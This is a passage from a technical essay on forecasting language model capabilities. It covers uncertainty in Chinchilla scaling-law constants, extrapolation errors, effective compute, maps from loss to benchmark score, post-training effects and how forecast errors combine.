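| 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run (3.5 trillion, 71 trillion) | 1.762 | 1.856 | 0.09 |

For the largest run, the choice of constants changes the loss by almost twice as much as the whole hundredfold range of compute did.

Losses are comparable only within one version. Chinchilla's loss is 1.974 under the refit and GPT-3's is 1.976 under the original constants, so comparing those two numbers would make the models look equally good. Chinchilla's loss is lower in both versions, by 0.056 nats in the original and 0.035 in the refit.

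In a chained forecast, the mixing usually happens between steps, when the forecaster fits a score map to losses calculated a few years ago with the original constants and then calculates the new model's loss with the refit. Going from GPT-3 to the 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run should lower the loss by 0.21 nats with the original constants or 0.15 with the refit. With mixed constants the drop is 0.12 or 0.25, depending on which set is used for which model. Using one set throughout removes most of the disagreement about E, because a constant added to every loss cancels when losses are compared.

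The advice on how to split compute between model size and text has held up better than the constants. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla and found that ratio by two other methods. The refit also gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concluded that the recommendation is robust to perturbations of the analysis's inputs. A moderate mistake in the split also has little effect on loss. Under the refit, doubling Chinchilla's size and halving its training text raises its loss by 0.004 nats.

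### Why the constants are hard to pin down

Over the range of the data, a curve with a higher floor E and steeper exponents can closely match one with a lower floor and gentler exponents. The two diverge only at larger scales, where the forecaster wants to use them. The refit and the original differ by this kind of trade-off between floor and exponents.

Forecasters therefore have to vary the constants together. Varying B alone by its standard error would give absurd results, because in any refit a higher B comes with a higher β. A better method is to draw many random resamples of the training runs, refit the whole formula to each, and look at the spread of the predicted losses.

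Even that may understate the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to each of four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Marin's Delphi models. They used the standard method, which starts the optimizer from a grid of initial guesses and keeps the best result. Then they searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

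Part of this came from poor optimisation, as the standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value. Better software doesn't remove the problem, because on artificial data Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the optimum but whose compute estimates differed 75-fold. These factors correspond to small differences in loss because the curve is so flat. Around the 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run, a 146-fold range in compute changes loss by only about 3%. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei's test went 300 times beyond the data, while applying Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to that run means going half a million times beyond the largest budget in their fixed-compute experiments, 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

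Small decisions in the fitting then determine which curve gets published. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 described how they had fitted their curves and only 19 shared analysis code. It then refitted laws to three collections of models, changing one decision at a time. When the fitting software started from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, it returned almost exactly those constants, even though a full search found a better fit to the same data. In another collection, leaving out the embedding parameters (the table that converts tokens into numbers) gave a law that diverged more and more at large scales. Limiting the fit to models below about 100 million parameters also greatly shifted the predicted best split. Using the approximation C = 6ND made no visible difference.

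### How large the errors are in practice

A good fit to existing runs is weak evidence that a law can predict new ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, showed this on the reconstructed Chinchilla data. The formula fit the full dataset well, including the runs that used the most compute. When they fitted it only to smaller runs, leaving a fiftyfold gap in compute, its predictions for the largest runs were noticeably worse, and they worsened further as the gap grew. Their noisy quadratic system, which also accounts for batch size (the amount of text processed between updates to the language model), extrapolated better over gaps of up to a thousandfold. It is less useful to outsiders because they rarely know the batch size.

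Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) provide the broadest evidence on typical errors in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected 485 published models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, each time hiding the largest models in the family and predicting their losses from the rest. The best error they could typically get was about 4%, compared with an average of 18% from assuming that the large model would be no better than the best small one. But at Chinchilla's scale, a 4% difference in loss still corresponds to about a 15-fold difference in compute.

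Much of that 4% is noise that no formula can remove. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point can change its loss by up to 3.5%, according to earlier studies reviewed by Choshen and colleagues. In a small family, one model with an unusual loss can distort the fit, so they recommend using at least five models and prefer several small models to a single large one. They also recommend including losses from partway through each training run, but excluding the first 10 billion tokens. For the OPT and Pythia families, this cut the error from above 15% to between 4% and 10%.

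Forecasts are much more accurate within a carefully controlled family of models. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model was within 0.2%, about a twentieth of the typical best-case error in Choshen and colleagues' collection. The choice of curve mattered as well as the consistent training. When *Meta Models* (2026) fitted the plain Chinchilla formula to the 81 smaller Delphi runs and predicted seven larger ones, the average error was 0.149 nats, against 0.018 for Marin's own forecast. An error of 0.149 nats is nearly as large as the entire gap the formula predicts between GPT-3 and a model with 110 times its compute. The best method in *Meta Models* trained a second model to correct the formula's errors, which reduced the average error to 0.009 nats, though it missed the largest run by 0.032.

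Some of the error may come from the formula's assumption that the two penalties add, so that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. Kaplan and colleagues' older formula let the penalties interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines that interaction with separate exponents for size and data, and tests the result on the runs behind Farseer, the newer loss law mentioned earlier. The new formula's error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting larger models, and less than half when predicting longer training. For runs far outside the data in both model size and training length, the two formulas were almost equally inaccurate when fitted to the full set of runs. Allowing interaction seems to improve predictions, but not enough to make distant extrapolation reliable.

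### Repeated text

The D in the formula stands for text that the model sees once. Hoffmann and colleagues say that their results seem not to depend on the dataset as long as training doesn't go through it more than once. Chinchilla was a slight exception, since its training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. When a developer runs short of text and repeats it, the model learns less from each repeat than it would from the same amount of new text.

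*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) handles this by replacing D with a smaller, effective number of tokens:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes mean three repeats, which gives D′ ≈ 3.7U, so training on them is worth 93% as much as training on 4U fresh tokens. Fifteen passes are worth about as much as 10U fresh tokens.

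The correction for repetition is negligible for the sparse design in the previous section, which makes 2.2 passes over 50 trillion tokens. It reduces the effective token count from 110 trillion to 108 trillion. Even fifteen passes would raise the data penalty by only about 15% under the refit, and that penalty is already small at this scale. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to cause a large forecast error.

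Overfitting is the larger danger. A model that is very large for its supply of unique text can start to memorise it, which raises its loss on new text. The Chinchilla formula can't represent this, because a larger N always lowers the loss in the formula. The experiments behind the correction used models of up to 9 billion parameters, and nobody outside the laboratories knows whether R* is the same for models hundreds of times larger. Developers can also delay overfitting by changing how they train, which would change the constants again.

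### One recipe, one tokenizer, one test text

A loss law describes models built in one particular way. According to Marin, Delphi uses a particular mixture of web pages, code and mathematical text, a tokenizer with 128,256 entries, a specific optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and a rule that sets the size of the adjustments according to how long training will last. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) adds that what a model learns also depends on whether signals pass cleanly through it at the available numerical precision, and on how much noise interferes with the optimiser. If any of these gets worse as models grow, the large model's loss will be higher than the law predicts.

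Choshen and colleagues found that all five constants often differ greatly between model families, but borrowing the size constants from another family sometimes still works. Using these constants and measurements taken while training a single 1-billion-parameter model, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to within 1%. For the 175-billion-parameter OPT, the error was 37% when they started from an 8.7-billion-parameter model and 15% when they started from a 30-billion-parameter model.

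It isn't always obvious whether two laws differ because of the recipe or the fitting. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* noted that, for Gopher's compute, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula recommends 40 billion parameters, whereas results on C4, a public collection of web text, point to about 70 billion. Most of this gap was probably due to the fitting error that Besiroglu and colleagues found a year later, rather than the difference in training data, because the refitted constants recommend 72 billion for the original data too.

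Two models that predict text equally well can have different losses per token if their tokenizers differ, because the loss depends on how much text each token covers. A model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token, where the average token is 4 bytes long, has a loss of 0.5 nats per byte. With a tokenizer that averages 4.4 bytes per token, an equally good model would have a loss of 2.2 nats per token. That 10% difference is larger than the reduction the formula predicts from a thousandfold increase in compute at this scale. Comparing losses across developers therefore requires converting them to nats per byte first.

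Even losses measured per byte are comparable only on the same test text, because code is far more predictable than posts on a web forum. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models to study how the gaps between different kinds of test text change with scale. They point out that averaging over many kinds of text gives a clean trend but hides the differences between them. A law fitted to the average may therefore be precise but give little information about loss on the kind of text that resembles the benchmark.

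### Better algorithms and effective compute

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants describe the training methods of 2022. A developer with better methods reaches the same loss with less compute. Forecasters usually account for this with effective compute, the amount the 2022 methods would have needed to reach that loss. If new methods are three times as efficient, forecasters treat a run of 10²⁷ FLOP as 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and put the larger number into the old formula.

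Epoch AI's median estimate is that algorithms improve threefold each year, which multiplies effective compute by 81 over four years. The formula then uses values of N and D that are each nine times those of the actual model. With the original constants, this lowers the predicted loss for the 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run from 1.762 to 1.729. If algorithms had improved only twofold a year, the predicted loss would be 1.739.

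Forecasters can easily count the same progress twice. If the formula's constants come from a recent family of models, they already reflect that family's methods, so only later improvements should be added. If the formula assumes Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and data, adding an estimate of past progress that includes the switch to this split counts the switch twice. Gains from post-training should be left out of the loss forecast because they raise task scores without improving text prediction.

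A more basic difficulty is that a better method may not reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. The switch from Kaplan and colleagues' split between parameters and tokens to Chinchilla's is a good example, because we can calculate its effect from the formula. We start with GPT-3 and scale it up by the old advice (5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens for each tenfold increase in compute). We then use the refitted constants to find how much less compute a model with 20 tokens per parameter would need for the same loss.

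| Compute under the old advice | Parameters | Tokens | Gain from the new split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5.8 billion | 93 billion | 1.0 times |
| 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 times |
| 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.3 trillion | 970 billion | 5.3 times |

A laboratory that tried the new split at 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP would have seen no benefit, and one that tried it at GPT-3's scale would have badly underestimated the benefit for a training run a hundred times larger.

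In general, a new method is worth a constant factor only if it shifts the curve without changing its exponents. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Li and colleagues cite early work in which better architectures changed only the floor of the curve, and later work suggesting that they change more than that. Exponents differ between the model families that Choshen and colleagues studied, which suggests that a constant factor is at best an approximation.

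This also makes historical rates of progress hard to extend. Methods improved while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, so a measured gain of three times a year may partly reflect using the methods at larger scales. If compute grows more slowly, the apparent rate of algorithmic progress could fall even if researchers have as many good ideas. A forecaster can run the formula with annual gains of two, three and four times to see how much the result changes, but this still assumes that one factor applies at every scale.

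### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

A developer that knows its own recipe can avoid most of these problems. OpenAI showed this in March 2023, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Before training GPT-4, it had trained much smaller models with the same methods, the largest of them using about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a curve with compute as the only input:

L(C) = aC^b + c

The constant c corresponds to E, and b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as compute grows. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The final loss was almost exactly on the curve, although the report showed this in a chart and gave no percentage error.

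The extrapolation distance was about 10,000, far more than the 50-fold gap at which the Chinchilla formula already predicted poorly in Li and Maddison's test. But OpenAI had removed nearly all other sources of error. The small models used the same tokenizer and methods as GPT-4, so OpenAI didn't need effective compute. It also knew the compute of every run and measured the loss on a single body of text, its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

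The prediction of GPT-4's loss showed that a loss law can hold over a very large extrapolation in compute. But OpenAI did not publish the law's constants or GPT-4's compute, parameter count or token count, so outsiders had no numbers from it to use in their own forecasts.

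## Predicting task scores from loss

The last step uses the score map to turn the predicted loss into a task score. Forecasters broadly agree on the shape of a loss law but not of a score map. Curves that fit today's weak models equally well can predict scores for a stronger model that differ by tens of points.

### Three curves

The simplest score map is a straight line, score = a − bL. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range, and a line has only two constants to estimate, so it is practical when a forecaster has only a handful of published models. McAleese's regression of scores on loss for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, is an example. But a line extended far enough predicts scores below chance or above 100%.

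Gadre and colleagues proposed an exponential in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, after training 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The error is the share of questions the model gets wrong, averaged over many tasks. The constant ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ are fitted to the data. The slope of this curve is γ × (ε − error), so improvement speeds up as loss falls. A model whose error is 20 points below ε improves twice as much when its loss falls by another 0.01 nats as one whose error is 10 points below ε.

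This shape makes sense when the model must write out an exact answer. If the answer has five tokens and the model's loss is 0.2 nats per token, the probability of writing all five correctly is e^(−5 × 0.2), or 37%. At a loss of 0.1, it is 61%. The formula reduces to this calculation when ε and k are 1 and γ is the number of tokens. Gadre and colleagues let all three constants vary because they averaged over many kinds of task.

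The third curve is an S-shaped one, the sigmoid, with four constants:

score = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here a is the chance level, b is the highest reachable score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between a and b, and k sets the steepness. Of the three forms, only the sigmoid behaves sensibly at both high and low loss. For weak models, though, it is hard to tell from an exponential, because when L is far above L₀ the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and without it the sigmoid is an exponential.

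The table compares the three curves on an invented four-choice test. The sigmoid runs from 25% to 100%, with its midpoint at a loss of 1.9 and k = 10. The other two curves pass through the sigmoid's first two points, and the exponential has the same 25% floor.

| Loss | Straight line | Exponential | Sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 2.1 | 33.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
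| 2.0 | 39.3% | 47.5% | 45.2% |
| 1.9 | 44.7% | 81.5% | 62.5% |
| 1.8 | 50.1% | 167% | 79.8% |

A forecaster whose best model scores 34% cannot choose between these curves from the data. The sigmoid is the safest default for a single benchmark, but models on its lower half give almost no information about the ceiling b, so the forecaster has to assume a value for it.

In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 team used a sigmoid to forecast how the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would score on ARC-Challenge. The team first fitted the relationship between training compute and the loss on the test's correct answers, using small models trained with up to 10²² FLOP. It then fitted the sigmoid from that loss to accuracy, using the small models and the older Llama 2 models, which were trained with far more compute. The forecast was only slightly too low, although the final model used nearly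 4,000 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones.

This is good evidence for the method, but the case was favourable. The Llama 2 models supplied points high on the curve that the small models couldn't reach. The final model also scored about 96%, where a sigmoid is almost flat and a moderate error in the loss barely changes the predicted score.

Gadre and colleagues also needed stronger models for the score map than for the loss law. The models used to fit the loss law took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, and those used to fit the score map took 2.7 × 10²⁰, mostly for one model with 1.4 billion parameters. The chain then predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which had used 20 times more compute, with a relative error of 0.05%. The relative error grew to 10.64% when they left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the score map, or about 5 points if the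 true error rate was near 50%. The 0.05% was partly luck, since the same method had a relative error of 2.94% for models trained on a different collection of text.

### Which loss to use

In these formulas, L can be the loss on general text, such as the web collection C4 that Gadre and colleagues used, or the loss on the task's correct answers, as in the Llama 3 forecast and Bhagia and colleagues' model-ladder study.

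Measuring loss on general text is more convenient because one loss law works for every task. But much of that text is unrelated to any given task. If a model gets better at predicting sports reports, its average loss falls, and the score map then predicts a higher chemistry score.

Loss on the correct answers is closer to what the test measures, and it often starts to fall while the score is still at chance. But each task then needs its own loss law, which requires running the models on that task's questions. This loss is also more vulnerable to test questions leaking into the training text, because the model may have memorised the answers, and its low loss on them won't carry over to new questions.

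### A map derived from theory

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to interpret loss without fitting it to test scores. Their Direct Approach considers how much of a model's writing an expert would need to read to tell it from a human's. If the expert can't tell after reading a whole scientific paper, Barnett and Besiroglu infer that the model can write papers as well as a human, because the expert could have used any lack of competence to tell them apart.

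The calculation uses the reducible loss, L − E, where L is the model's loss and E is the floor. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, the reducible loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. It is also the average evidence, in nats per token, that an ideal judge gets from human text about whether a human or the model wrote it. A judge who starts with even odds needs ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats of evidence to be 90% sure (odds of 9 to 1), which takes roughly 2.2/(L − E) tokens. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* points out that halving the reducible loss doubles the number of tokens the judge must read.

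With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.23 nats, so an ideal judge would need about 10 tokens. Human judges are slower, so the Direct Approach multiplies this length by a slowdown factor. With Epoch AI's median guess of 53 for that factor, a human would need about 500 tokens of Chinchilla's writing, less than a page.

A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. To pass as human over that length, a model would need a reducible loss of about 0.021 nats. At 20 tokens per parameter, the original constants imply that this takes about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues imply about 5 × 10²⁸, nearly 90 times less. An error in E cancels in most chained forecasts but not in this one, because the result depends on how far the loss is from E.

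Epoch AI used this calculation to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. It polled its own staff to get ranges for the two judged quantities. The required length had an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the slowdown factor had a central 70% interval of about 10 to 290. Epoch called the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective input. Combined with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, the model gave a 57% chance that developers would have enough compute by 2030.

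Critics object that E is only the loss that one kind of model approaches on one kind of text, so it may not equal the true unpredictability of language. They add that a model that imitates internet text perfectly might still be unable to do new science. Supporters reply that a flexible enough model with enough data should come close to the true value, and that the method is meant to give only an upper bound on the compute needed. A model could be excellent at research and still write in an obviously non-human way, so it might need much less compute than the calculation suggests.

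That reply covers models that are useful without being good mimics, but it doesn't cover an error in E. If real text is more predictable than E implies, a judge could still detect a model at the calculated loss, and the supposed upper bound would be too low. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute, which seems right. The forecast doesn't predict a score on any particular benchmark, so it can't replace a fitted score map.

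### How many tasks follow a curve

A model's average score over many tasks is much easier to predict than its score on a single task. Gadre and colleagues predicted the error rate of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on four separate tasks, for each of three training collections. The predictions were off by 2% to 82% of the true value, and the worst were for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. They predicted the same models' average error rate over 17 tasks to within 3%.

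In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested and sorted them by how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. Scores on the other 28 either got worse, changed direction partway, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks in the successful average because at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance on each. This criterion excludes many tasks whose scores are hard to predict from loss. The 39% isn't a general rate either, because the largest model in the data had 6.9 billion parameters, and on a hard task all models up to that size may score near chance. A forecaster working with stronger models, and with a benchmark on which they score in the middle of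 the range, should expect a higher rate, though nobody has measured how much higher.

The text used to measure loss can also change the conclusion. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another public collection. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to score much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better.

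Both comparisons used the same models and scores, and differed only in the horizontal axis. C4 is filtered to keep English text, so models trained on it predict code poorly. This moves them to the right on a chart of code loss without affecting their HellaSwag scores. A forecaster who pools models from several developers faces the same problem, because models trained on data that resemble the test text will tend to show a lower loss than equally able models trained on other data.

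Small details of the setup can also change the trend. Ten of the tasks also appear in Magnusson and colleagues (2025), where three showed clearly different trends. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction as loss fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson and colleagues' data because their models covered too narrow a range of losses. A flat or noisy plot may therefore mean only that the models' losses are too similar.

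### What loss leaves out

Even loss on the correct answers doesn't capture how probability is split among the wrong ones, which also affects accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer on a four-choice question, a loss of 0.92 nats. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong answer gets 0.5, the model chooses that one, though the loss is the same.

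Once the right answer has more than half of the probability among the listed choices, the model must choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when the right answer has less than half, its probability gives little information about whether the model will choose it. Larger models tend to give more probability to both the right and wrong answers, presumably because they learn what a plausible answer looks like. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

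Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these variations don't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy responds to them non-linearly. A shift in probability from one wrong answer to another affects accuracy only when one of them was close to overtaking the right answer. Softer measures don't solve the problem. The Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities, follows compute more closely than accuracy does, but still much less closely than the loss on the right answer, because it also depends on the wrong answers.

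However, a score map can work even if the variations never cancel, as long as models with the same loss have roughly the same pattern of wrong answers, so that the total effect on accuracy is the same. Whether they do depends mostly on their training data, which is the reason to fit a score map to models trained on the same data.

### Holding the training data fixed

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested which differences between models change the relation between their loss on general text and their loss on tasks. The training data determined this relation. Model size, training settings and the tokenizer had little effect, as did switching from a transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture.

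Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) go further in *Small-Scale Experiments*, holding that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they have the same loss. They call this the perplexity–capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the loss). They mostly assume it, citing Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose results are about loss on tasks, not accuracy. *Small-Scale Experiments* also includes its own check, which compares two transformer designs at sizes from 4 to 134 million parameters. On several easy tests, including the simpler half of ARC, both designs followed the same curve of accuracy against loss.

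Nicholas Lourie and Kyunghyun Cho worked on both this paper and the 2025 one that found most tasks unpredictable. The two results are compatible. If two models with the same loss always get the same score, loss is a reliable way to compare designs, but that doesn't mean anyone can predict the score at a loss no model has reached. When scores on a task jump suddenly at a certain loss, models with the same loss can still always get the same score, but the jump can be impossible to forecast from the models below it.

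Because of this correspondence, a laboratory can justifiably fit a map from loss to task score on its own small models and keep using it after changing the architecture. Lourie and colleagues state that changing the training data breaks the correspondence. It is therefore much less useful to outsiders, because rival developers train on different text and change their data mixture from one model to the next.

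Predicting task scores from loss can fail badly. The Intern-NCP Team in Shanghai trained an 8.9-billion-parameter model on 5.73 trillion tokens, then continued training three versions of it on different data mixtures with the same budget. According to the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), each version ended with a lower training loss than the one before but scored worse on most tasks.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
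| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.6% | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 43.7% | 41.7% | 37.2% |
| MMLU, science subjects | 61.8% | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| Loss on worked mathematics solutions (nats) | 0.574 | 0.595 | 0.608 |

Each version's training loss came from its own mixture, and a mixture of easier text gives a lower loss even if the model learns less from it. So the result doesn't contradict the correspondence, which applies only when the data stay the same. When the team measured all three versions on one fixed set of 177,202 worked solutions, ranking them by loss gave the correct order in programming, mathematics, science and logic. With only three versions, each ranking had a one-in-six chance of being right by accident, so this is modest support for measuring loss on text that resembles the task.

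HellaSwag showed the opposite, with scores of 66.4%, 67.3% and 67.3%. For this test the team compared the probability of the right continuation with that of the most probable wrong one, the comparison that matters under Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation. The average margin rose from 0.097 to 0.099 to 0.101, which correctly ranked the first version below the other two.

In the same report, lower loss corresponds less closely to higher scores when the new model is compared with OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data. After the first stage of training, the new model's loss was 0.091 nats lower and its average score was 2.45 points higher. After the second stage, its loss was still 0.027 nats lower, but its average advantage had shrunk to 0.59 points and its HumanEval score was 3.7 points worse. The team attributes this to code making up only about 10% of the second-stage data,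 so a model can fit the whole mixture better and still get worse at code.

Loss on the correct answers didn't predict these second-stage results either. The report measures it in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Test | Loss on reference answers, OLMo → new model | Score, OLMo → new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 0.362 → 0.339 (better) | 49.3% → 45.6% (worse) |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.443 → 0.454 (worse) | 49.0% → 50.9% (better) |
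| GSM8K | 0.356 → 0.381 (worse) | 79.7% → 83.0% (better) |

On all three tests, one measure improved while the other got worse. After the first stage, both had improved on all three. One likely reason is that the reference answer is only one of many correct solutions, so a model that has learned a different style of solution can score higher while assigning the reference a lower probability. The differences are small, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 3.7 points is about six of them. Loss may still distinguish models with very different scores, but these results suggest that scatter of a few points remains even with the same data and a task-specific loss.

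### Post-training and computation while answering

All these score maps describe base models, which have only learned to predict text. The models companies release have also gone through post-training, and many write long chains of reasoning before answering. Both post-training and reasoning can greatly raise a score without improving text prediction.

In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek showed how much a model's task scores can rise after text-prediction training ends. It trained a base model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When the model answered each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer, the score reached 86.7%. All three scores came from the same text-prediction run,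 which had one final loss, so no score map from that loss could have given all of them.

Fitting the map to released models doesn't solve this, because newer models usually have both a lower loss and more post-training. Suppose an older model has a loss of 1.90 and scores 50%, and a newer one has a loss of 1.85 and scores 70%. A straight line through them rises 4 points for each 0.01-nat drop in loss and predicts 82% for a model with a loss of 1.82. If 12 of the 20 points came from better post-training, the lower loss added only 1.6 points per 0.01 nats. A third model with the same post-training as the second would then score about 75%. The 82% prediction depends on post-training continuing to improve in step with loss.

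That assumption can fail in either direction. A company that suddenly increases post-training, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, will beat the forecast. Once post-training takes up a large share of the budget, further increases become expensive and the gains may slow.

Reinforcement learning seems to follow its own scaling curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study these curves and found that the share of held-out problems a model solves follows a sigmoid as reinforcement learning compute grows. Some choices in the training method changed the ceiling, while others changed only how quickly the model approached it. A method that looks better in a short run can therefore do worse in a long one.

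For their best method, they fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and correctly predicted the rest. This is encouraging, but the extrapolation distance was only 2, compared with about 10,000 for OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss. The held-out problems were also of the same kind as the training problems, and the curve gives much less information about a benchmark that differs from them.

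A forecaster also can't simply add the gain from post-training to a base model's score, because that gain depends on how the base model was trained. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of text-prediction training, which lowers the final loss. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), cited in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, found that skipping this step improved the results of later fine-tuning on example answers. A base model with a higher loss can therefore become the better released model.

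A forecast for a released model needs at least two inputs that the chain doesn't provide: how much post-training the developer will do, and how much computation the model may use for each answer. Outsiders rarely know the first. They can fix the second by forecasting the score under a stated setting, such as one attempt per question with a limit on reasoning length. Without a stated setting, two people can test the same model, get scores 15 points apart, and disagree about whether the forecast was right.

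## How errors pass from one step to the next

A chained forecast contains errors in compute (expressed as a factor), in loss (in nats) and in the map from loss to score (in percentage points). To compare them, a forecaster has to convert the first two into percentage points, using the slopes of the two fitted curves.

### The rule

Let x be the base-2 logarithm of training compute, so that adding 1 to x means doubling the compute. The new model's loss L and score S are then

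L = f(x) + e₁

S = g(L) + e₂

where f is the loss law and g is the score map. The terms e₁ and e₂ are the amounts by which the real model departs from each fitted curve, whether because the curve is wrong or because real models scatter around it. The forecaster has only a guess at x, which is too low by u doublings. If the guess is too high, u is negative.

Over a short enough range a curve is nearly straight, so a small change in its input changes its output by the slope times that change. With slopes f′ and g′, the actual loss differs from the predicted one by f′u + e₁. The score map multiplies this difference by g′ and adds its own error:

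actual score − forecast ≈ g′ × (f′u + e₁) + e₂

If the three errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the typical errors) add once all three are in points:

σ² = (g′f′)²σᵤ² + g′²σ₁² + σ₂²

Here σᵤ, σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of u, e₁ and e₂. The compute error is multiplied by both slopes, f′ and g′, but no term in the formula multiplies one error by another. The common claim that errors in a chain multiply is therefore true only of the slopes. If the errors themselves multiplied, a perfect loss law would make the whole forecast perfect, however bad the score map was.

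### An example in round numbers

Suppose the loss falls by 0.02 nats per doubling of compute, which is roughly the slope at Chinchilla's scale, and the score rises by 2 points for every 0.01 nats the loss falls, or 200 points per nat. Each doubling then raises the score by 4 points. The predicted loss is 1.85 nats, and the error sizes below are standard deviations.

| Source | Size of error | Conversion | Effect on score |
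| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Factor of 3, or 1.58 doublings | 4 points per doubling | 6.3 points |
| Loss law | 1%, or 0.0185 nats | 200 points per nat | 3.7 points |
| Scatter around the score map | 6 points | None needed | 6 points |

If the errors are independent, the total is √(6.3² + 3.7² + 6²) ≈ 9.5 points. Squaring gives larger errors more weight, so a perfect loss law would reduce the total only to 8.7, while knowing the compute exactly would reduce it to about 7. If all three errors are in the same direction, the total is 16 points.

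Errors in the loss law matter more for larger models, because each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less, so a given gain in score corresponds to a smaller change in loss. At 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, under Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, a doubling lowers the loss by only about 0.007 nats. If the benchmark still gains 4 points per doubling, the score map must have a slope of about 570 points per nat, and a 1% error in loss then shifts the predicted score by 10 points instead of 3.7. The compute error still contributes 6.3 points, and the total error rises to about 13.

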